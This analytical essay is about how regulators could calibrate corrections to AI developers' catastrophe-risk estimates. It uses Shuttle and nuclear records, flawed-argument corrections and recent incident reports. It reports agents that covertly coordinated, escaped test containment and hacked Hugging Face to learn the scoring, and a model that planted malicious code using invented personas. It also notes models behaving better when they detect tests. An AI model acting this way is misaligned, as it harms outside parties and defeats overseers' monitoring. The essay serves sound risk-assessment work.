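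The reviewer must also decide which number to correct. In its August argument, Anthropic breaks each part of the misalignment risk into the probability of the problem, the expected harm if it occurs, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Misalignment here means roughly that a model's internal reasoning works towards something a reasonable observer would clearly object to. If the company understated all three numbers by half, their product would be an eighth of the true figure. A correction factor calculated from errors in whole estimates already includes this compounding, so a reviewer who applied it to each of the three numbers would correct the same error three times.

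### What a clean record can show

Once enough projects are finished, a government can check an uplift against their actual costs. The same kind of check hardly works for an AI risk estimate, because catastrophes are so rare, at least if the developers are right.

A developer-year is one company operating for one year. Suppose every developer claims a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe. If the claims are right, the chance of getting through 100 developer-years without a catastrophe is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. If the true odds are ten times higher, the annual risk is about 1% and the chance falls to 37%. A clean record is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely if the claims are right as it is if the odds are ten times higher. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would be 71% confident in the developers' figure after seeing a clean record.

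The record would need about 330 clean developer-years, or 33 years with ten companies, to favour the claims by 20 to 1. If the claimed risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, it would need about 3,300 developer-years.

Even this is too generous, because the calculation treats the years as independent and the risk as constant. Companies that train and test their models in similar ways may share the same mistake, and years without disaster from weaker models are little evidence about a stronger one. Tegmark and Bostrom raised a further problem in 2005, when writing about particle accelerators. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, people can only ever look back on a record of survival, so survival alone is poor evidence that the risk was small.

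One catastrophe in 100 developer-years would favour the higher risk by about 4 to 1, but relying on a catastrophe would be a terrible way to calibrate a correction.

Risk estimates can be tested much sooner against smaller incidents, which happen more often. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, recommend checking whether a risk estimate also predicts the frequency of smaller, more common disasters. Suppose a developer claims a 5% annual chance of some lesser but serious incident, and a correction that multiplies the odds by 10 raises this to 34%. The chance of ten developer-years without such an incident is 60% if the developer's figure is right and 1.5% if the corrected figure is right, so that record would favour the developer's figure by about 40 to 1. However, a company might forecast small incidents well and catastrophes badly. A correction factor learned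 from small incidents would be evidence about the company's general optimism, but much weaker evidence about its blind spots.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't depend on past catastrophes. They point out that when experts calculate a very small probability, the figure is valid only if their argument is sound. The experts may have used a mistaken theory, modelled the situation badly or made an arithmetic error, and the chance of such a mistake can be far larger than the probability they calculated.

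The full probability of catastrophe has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer claims that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the developer's argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.999 in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million. The corrected risk is therefore about 11 in a million, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

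The next table compares this with a factor of 10 on the odds, keeping the reviewer's two inputs the same throughout.

| Claimed risk | After a factor of 10 on the odds | After the flawed-argument correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 20% | 71% | 20% |

With these inputs, the flawed-argument correction sets a floor of about 1 in 100,000 on the corrected risk, however small the claimed risk is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper on how courts should treat official risk figures, mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The correction would give almost the same result for that claim as for a claim of one in a billion. A developer therefore gains little by lowering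 an estimate that is already below the floor, whereas with a fixed multiplier, the corrected risk would fall in proportion to the estimate.

The floor also helps when a developer describes a risk only in words. Suppose the developer calls the risk "very low", meaning under 1 in 100,000, and the reviewer puts the second part of the formula at 50 in 100,000. The corrected risk is then between 50 and 51 in 100,000, whatever figure the developer had in mind.

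Allowing for a rare flaw in a developer's argument barely changes larger risk estimates, so this correction can't replace the odds factor. It won't remove the bias of a developer that habitually says 5% when it should say 34%.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, an unknown flaw in an estimate could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. When the claimed risk is one in a billion, though, almost any other value would be higher. They also apply this reasoning to their own paper. In their main example, the correction raises a claimed risk of one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who thought there was a 90% chance that their method was wrong should still settle on about one in ten million, a hundred times the original claim.

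### Where the inputs would come from

To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues begin with retractions of scientific papers. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 articles. By one statistical model's estimate, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that range is a lower bound on serious errors, because most flawed papers are never retracted.

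Ord and colleagues also look at calculation mistakes. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though a wrong dose can kill. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results. Risk analysts probably calculate more carefully than busy nurses, and Ord and colleagues consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable error rate for each simple calculation.

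Small error rates add up over a long argument. Before physicists switched on a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, one analysis put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion a year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the claimed risk.

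The argument for the collider's safety did turn out to be flawed, because it ignored the problem of inferring safety from one's own survival. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the flaw only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can still reach a correct conclusion, so the formula also needs the risk of catastrophe if the argument fails.

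A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw looks much too low for AI. Collider physicists could draw on well-tested theories and on cosmic rays, which have been producing similar collisions for billions of years. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* relies partly on the claim that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too. If "unlikely" leaves a 5% chance that the claim is false, and the risk of catastrophe in that case is 1%, the second part of the formula comes to 1 in 2,000.

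Outside reviews could supply better evidence than retraction rates. In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the independent AI evaluator METR, concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. A conclusion without adequate support may still be true, and one review cannot establish an error rate. But if reviewers examined 50 such arguments and found serious gaps in ten, a regulator would have a starting figure of 20%.

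Anthropic's case depends on noticing if its models misbehave, so monitoring failures also matter. Mowshowitz points out that the company overlooked 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended access to the internet, including three incidents of hacking real websites. It found them only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

The risk of catastrophe given a flaw is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues say there is very little idea what the value should be for a collider. In its February report, Anthropic says it would consider serious sabotage by AI models "highly plausible" if they routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, though this would also depend on the models' goals and how closely the company monitored them. That suggests a higher figure than for a collider, where a failed argument would still leave no established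 way for the machine to destroy the Earth, but it doesn't establish whether the figure is 1% or 30%.

The choice of inputs can therefore decide the result. If a reviewer varies both inputs from 0.1% to 10%, the second part of the formula ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. A developer that supplied its own inputs would have as much freedom to influence the result as the sponsor of a British hospital project has when scoring its own mitigation factors.

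One way round this is to start from an acceptable level of risk and work out what the inputs would have to be. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive, the second part of the formula had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster if it was flawed had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to work on it.

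A regulator could ask an AI developer the same question. If the regulator would tolerate a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe a year and thought the safety argument had a 5% chance of being flawed, the developer would have to show that a flaw would lead to catastrophe in fewer than 1 in 5,000 cases. That standard is demanding, but making a flaw less likely would make it easier to meet.

Independent arguments are the best way to reduce the chance that a risk estimate depends on a flawed argument. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both fail is only 1 in 10,000. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three lines of reasoning about black holes, so that if one failed, the next would still apply. But if two arguments share an assumption that has a 1 in 100 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 100. Many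 of Anthropic's claims share the assumption that models cannot hide their capabilities. That assumption could mislead a second team of reviewers, much as the assumption about old silos probably misled both teams of Sentinel estimators.

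## Finding past cases to calibrate the correction for AI developers

There has been no AI catastrophe to check estimates against, so a regulator could either borrow a correction factor from another industry or calculate one from developers' claims about smaller events. The factors from the Space Shuttle and nuclear power range from about 1.5 to 1,500. Developers' claims are more relevant, but few are precise enough to check.

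### The Space Shuttle

After the Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission of inquiry, collected NASA's estimates of the odds of losing a Shuttle. Engineers put the odds at about 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at about 1 in 100,000. Over the whole program, NASA flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68.

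| Who estimated | Risk per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights | Factor on the odds that matches the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 39% | 1.5 |
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in a million | 1,500 |

Because there were only two losses, the correction factor for the managers' estimate could be anywhere from about 180 to 5,500. The engineers may also have been more pessimistic than usual, since Feynman asked them after the accident.

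The managers had a reference class and rejected it. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, and thought special care might bring the failure rate for solid rockets a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets were unmanned, and that a vehicle carrying people must have a chance of success very close to 1. Their figure seems to have been more an assertion than a calculation. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) describes probabilistic methods as still gaining acceptance at the agency.

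NASA later used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk of losing the crew. *Shuttle Risk Progression* puts it at roughly 1 in 10 on the early flights and 1 in 90 by the end. By these estimates, even the engineers were too optimistic at first, and the 24 successful flights before Challenger had only about an 8% chance of happening. A follow-up, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), found that the risk changed in steps and sometimes rose, for instance when NASA traded safety margin for performance.

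The Shuttle's 135 flights test one organisation's claims about one vehicle, so they count as a single case for calibrating a correction. NASA's managers had incentives like an AI developer's, because they were assessing their own product and needed money and a full launch schedule. Feynman could not tell whether they exaggerated to keep the funds coming or sincerely believed their figure. Researchers offer the same two explanations for low cost estimates. An AI company's risk report presumably draws on both engineers and managers, but the Shuttle correction factor differs a thousandfold between the two groups' estimates.

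### Nuclear power and the count of meltdowns

In 1975 a study for the US government, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. His team traced the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to a meltdown and estimated the probability of each. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect about one meltdown. The actual number depends on which accidents count as meltdowns.

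| What counts | Events | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents at large power stations (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 |
| Reactors that melted in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |
| The same, plus partial melting in early and experimental reactors | About 12 | 1 in 1,700 | 12 |
| American power stations only, over about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |

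Three reactors melted down at Fukushima. If they count separately, the total is five meltdowns, and the chance of five or more independent meltdowns at the calculated rate is 0.4%. If they count as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is 8%, so it could be bad luck. Rasmussen's figure was per reactor, which is a reason to count five. But a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

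The industry's defenders would also leave out Chernobyl, a Soviet design that Western regulators would not have licensed. The American record alone is consistent with Rasmussen's figure, which implies a 22% chance of at least one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years. Critics can answer that anyone may find a reason to exclude a reactor after it has melted down. The exclusion is fair only if the analysts made it in advance, as Rasmussen's team arguably did by studying two American plants.

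The longest lists include accidents such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969, where some fuel melted but nobody outside the plant was seriously harmed. These should count if the claim was about any core damage rather than a full meltdown. Many calculated figures also cover only failures that begin inside the plant, not earthquakes or floods. Comparing such a figure with a record that includes Fukushima therefore tests both which hazards the analysis covered and whether its calculations were right.

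The Atomic Energy Commission, which ordered the study, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so it had a reason to want a low estimate. But Rasmussen's team published its method, so outsiders could criticize it. A 1978 review found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and the new regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. AI developers have no comparable data on component failures, so a factor of 3 to 12 is probably too small a correction for their estimates.

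If a developer claims a risk of 1 in 10,000, a factor of 3 raises it to 3 in 10,000 and the Shuttle managers' factor raises it to 13%. The choice of reference class therefore changes the answer more than 400-fold, whereas for Crossrail the choice among transport reference classes changed the P80 by at most a third.

### Hugging Face: the wrong model had the claim

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of AI agents that were each meant to work alone and without free access to the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Between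 11 and 13 July the agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

That same week, on 9 July, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers three models it was about to make widely available. The system card reported that in tests the models had been unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against "hardened", or well-protected, targets, and therefore fell short of "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. That claim seems to have failed within days, since OpenAI's technical report on the break-in concluded that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments".

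The claim did not quite fail, because a different model carried out most of the attack. That was an internal model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models in the system card, played a smaller part. One Sol agent ran commands on a Hugging Face server by reproducing a method that another agent had worked out, and was then refused wider access. That falls short of a complete attack by Sol alone. OpenAI does not seem to have published any assessment of the internal model beforehand, so there is no claim about that model to score.

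Outsiders also disagree with OpenAI about how to classify the internal model. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to have reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific questions. Part of OpenAI's definition of Critical is that a model can devise and execute a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. It is debatable whether 700 cooperating agents meet a definition written for "a model". A claim about a threshold is also hard to score while the developer alone decides whether a model has crossed it.

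OpenAI had plenty of evidence on which to base a forecast. Agents in training had begun leaving one another messages in May. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were probing the internal network, and staff decided not to stop the test. On 5 July they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software store. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. If it had been required to estimate the probability that agents would get out again at that point, the estimate could have been compared with what happened the next day.

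The closest thing to a correct warning came from outside the AI companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, summarised its study of the most advanced models inside four companies. It concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. METR gave no probability in that summary either, but it correctly identified the kind of event.

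### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests several developers' models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. Agents in a cybersecurity test had been acting against real people and organisations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented people to push for the code's approval. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

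Before the test, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and had rated the alignment risk as very low. Neither statement included a rate of attacks on real targets, with or without safeguards, so 10 bad runs in 122 can't show how far off Anthropic was. The comparison with Opus 4.8 could still be tested by running both models through the same scenario many times.

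AISI had not foreseen the incident either. It told The Record that the agent's conduct was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate", and that its test design was partly responsible, because AISI had left internet access on and turned safeguards off. AISI later replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often described such an attack as harmful. A developer who judged the risk from the model's stated views would have underestimated it.

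Anthropic judged the hacking incidents in its own tests more serious than the behaviour in its earlier system cards. So where its statements can be compared with later events at all, they were too favourable. But people examined these statements because something had gone wrong. A fair record would also need to include results like those in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier AISI study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), which tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no instance of it.

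### One forecast with numbers

OpenAI publishes some numerical forecasts of how often its models will give unsafe replies in ordinary use. Before releasing Sol, it took past conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new last reply for each, and used an automatic grader to count violations. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy.

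When OpenAI ran the same kind of simulation for GPT-5.5 and compared it with real traffic, the two rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, a far smaller error than any in the Shuttle or nuclear record. However, this factor measures how faithful the simulation is, not how accurate the published forecasts for GPT-5.5 were. OpenAI could not check those forecasts because it had since changed its method. The factor is also the same whether OpenAI forecasts 10 violations and 12 occur or forecasts 12 and 10 occur, so it cannot show whether OpenAI tends to be optimistic.

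Many outside tests provide a measured result but no forecast to compare it with. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. OpenAI's claim that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks was too general for the 66% result to confirm or contradict.

### How often reviewers disagree

METR has reviewed at least three of Anthropic's risk assessments and agreed with the rating each time. The first review was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The other two covered Claude Opus 4.6.

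In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed about how much the company's alignment tests could detect. The model might behave better when it recognises a test, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

In May, METR (2026) went further in criticizing Anthropic's evidence on the risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a whole field.

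All these criticisms suggest overconfidence in the evidence, but none changed a rating. If each review had an independent 63% chance of ending in disagreement, three agreements in a row would still happen 5% of the time, so the record rules out only high rates of disagreement. It also covers only one reviewer and one company.

In both 2026 reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic partly because the model had already been in public use without a disaster. Anthropic could not have known that when it released the model, which is when a correction has to be applied. Agreement between a developer and a reviewer is also weak evidence of accuracy, as it was between the Pentagon's two sets of cost estimators. The reviews therefore can't provide a ratio of claimed to actual risk.

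### Would small failures predict a catastrophe?

The events of early July support the objection that a company can forecast small, common failures well and still miss serious ones. OpenAI was forecasting the rate of harassing replies to a tenth of a reply per 100,000 while its agents were breaking out of their test environment. It could measure harassing replies because it had a vast number of ordinary conversations to learn from, but it had no comparable record of hundreds of agents organising themselves.

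The Shuttle's history suggests that some small failures are more informative than others. Hot gas had damaged the booster seals on several flights before a seal failure destroyed Challenger, and foam had struck the Shuttle on many launches before a foam strike fatally damaged Columbia. These were survivable versions of the fatal accidents, though managers took each safe landing as reassurance. For AI, the equivalents would be agents that leave a test environment, use passwords they have found, or tamper with their own logs. A developer's record of forecasting those events would be better evidence than its record of forecasting rude replies, but it still could not show how often such an event would lead to a catastrophe.

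The other objection is that AI models change too quickly for past cases to be a reliable guide. eWeek reports that in Anthropic's later simulations Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. The odds fell ninefold, so a rate estimated from one version would be badly wrong for the other. Some of the fall may not be real, because AISI found that newer Claude models more often remarked that they were being tested. Reviews become outdated just as quickly. By the time METR published its May review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that its conclusions did not cover that model.

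A defender of the correction can reply that it adjusts for the company's forecasting habits, which may change more slowly than its models, though nobody has measured whether they do. The stronger reply is that leaving an estimate alone means applying a factor of 1, and of the cases above, only the Shuttle engineers' estimate comes close to supporting that factor.

That reply supports the direction of the correction better than its size. The Shuttle and nuclear power are famous partly because of their accidents, and industries whose risk claims held up attract less study, so factors taken from these two are probably too high for a typical claim. A regulator could still apply both ends of the range, 3 and 1,500, and see whether the decision changes. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, a claim of 1 in 10 million passes even after a factor of 1,500, and a claim of 1 in 100 fails without any correction.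 A claim of 1 in 10,000 passes at a factor of 3 but fails at 1,500, so the regulator needs to settle which reference class fits only in cases like this.

### What developers would have to record

Incident databases already collect outcomes. For example, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) summarises the break-in and explains why it counts as an incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers. Calibration also requires an earlier claim to compare with each outcome.

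| What to record | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A defined event, a probability and a deadline | "Roughly comparable" behaviour could not be scored against AISI's test |
| The exact model, including internal ones | The published claim covered Sol, but another model led the attack |
| Safeguards, internet access and the number of agents | A result for the released models said little about hundreds of agents cooperating |
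| Every run, including those where nothing happened | Bad runs alone give no rate |
| Near misses | Control of the software store on 5 July did not lead to a new forecast |
| A fixed scoring method, or old forecasts rerun under the new one | OpenAI could not check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 |

An entry for 7 July might have read, "In the next week of cybersecurity tests, with production safeguards off, there is a 2% chance that any agent reaches the open internet without permission." The network logs alone would have been enough to score it.

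Such a record could become useful fairly quickly. Five developers that each released four models a year and made five forecasts per model would produce 100 forecasts a year. Suppose each forecast gave a 10% chance of some incident, and 25 incidents occurred. The best estimate of the correction would be a factor of 3 on the odds, with a 95% range from about 1.9 to 4.7 if the forecasts were independent. That range would be much narrower than the one from historical cases, but it would apply only to incidents of that size.

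Developers should not choose the questions, because they could pick events they are sure about, or state high probabilities for trivial ones to improve their average. An outside body would have to set the questions, hold the forecasts from the day they were made, and check the outcomes. Checking outcomes is expensive. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits on the Hugging Face case, relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable, and still missed a small part of the activity.

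Without safeguards, the record would also penalise candour, because a company that searched its logs thoroughly would find more incidents and receive a larger correction than one that hardly looked. METR acknowledged weighing a similar problem when drafting its report, since harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. Inspectors could reduce the advantage of not searching by drawing a random sample of runs from every developer and counting the incidents themselves.
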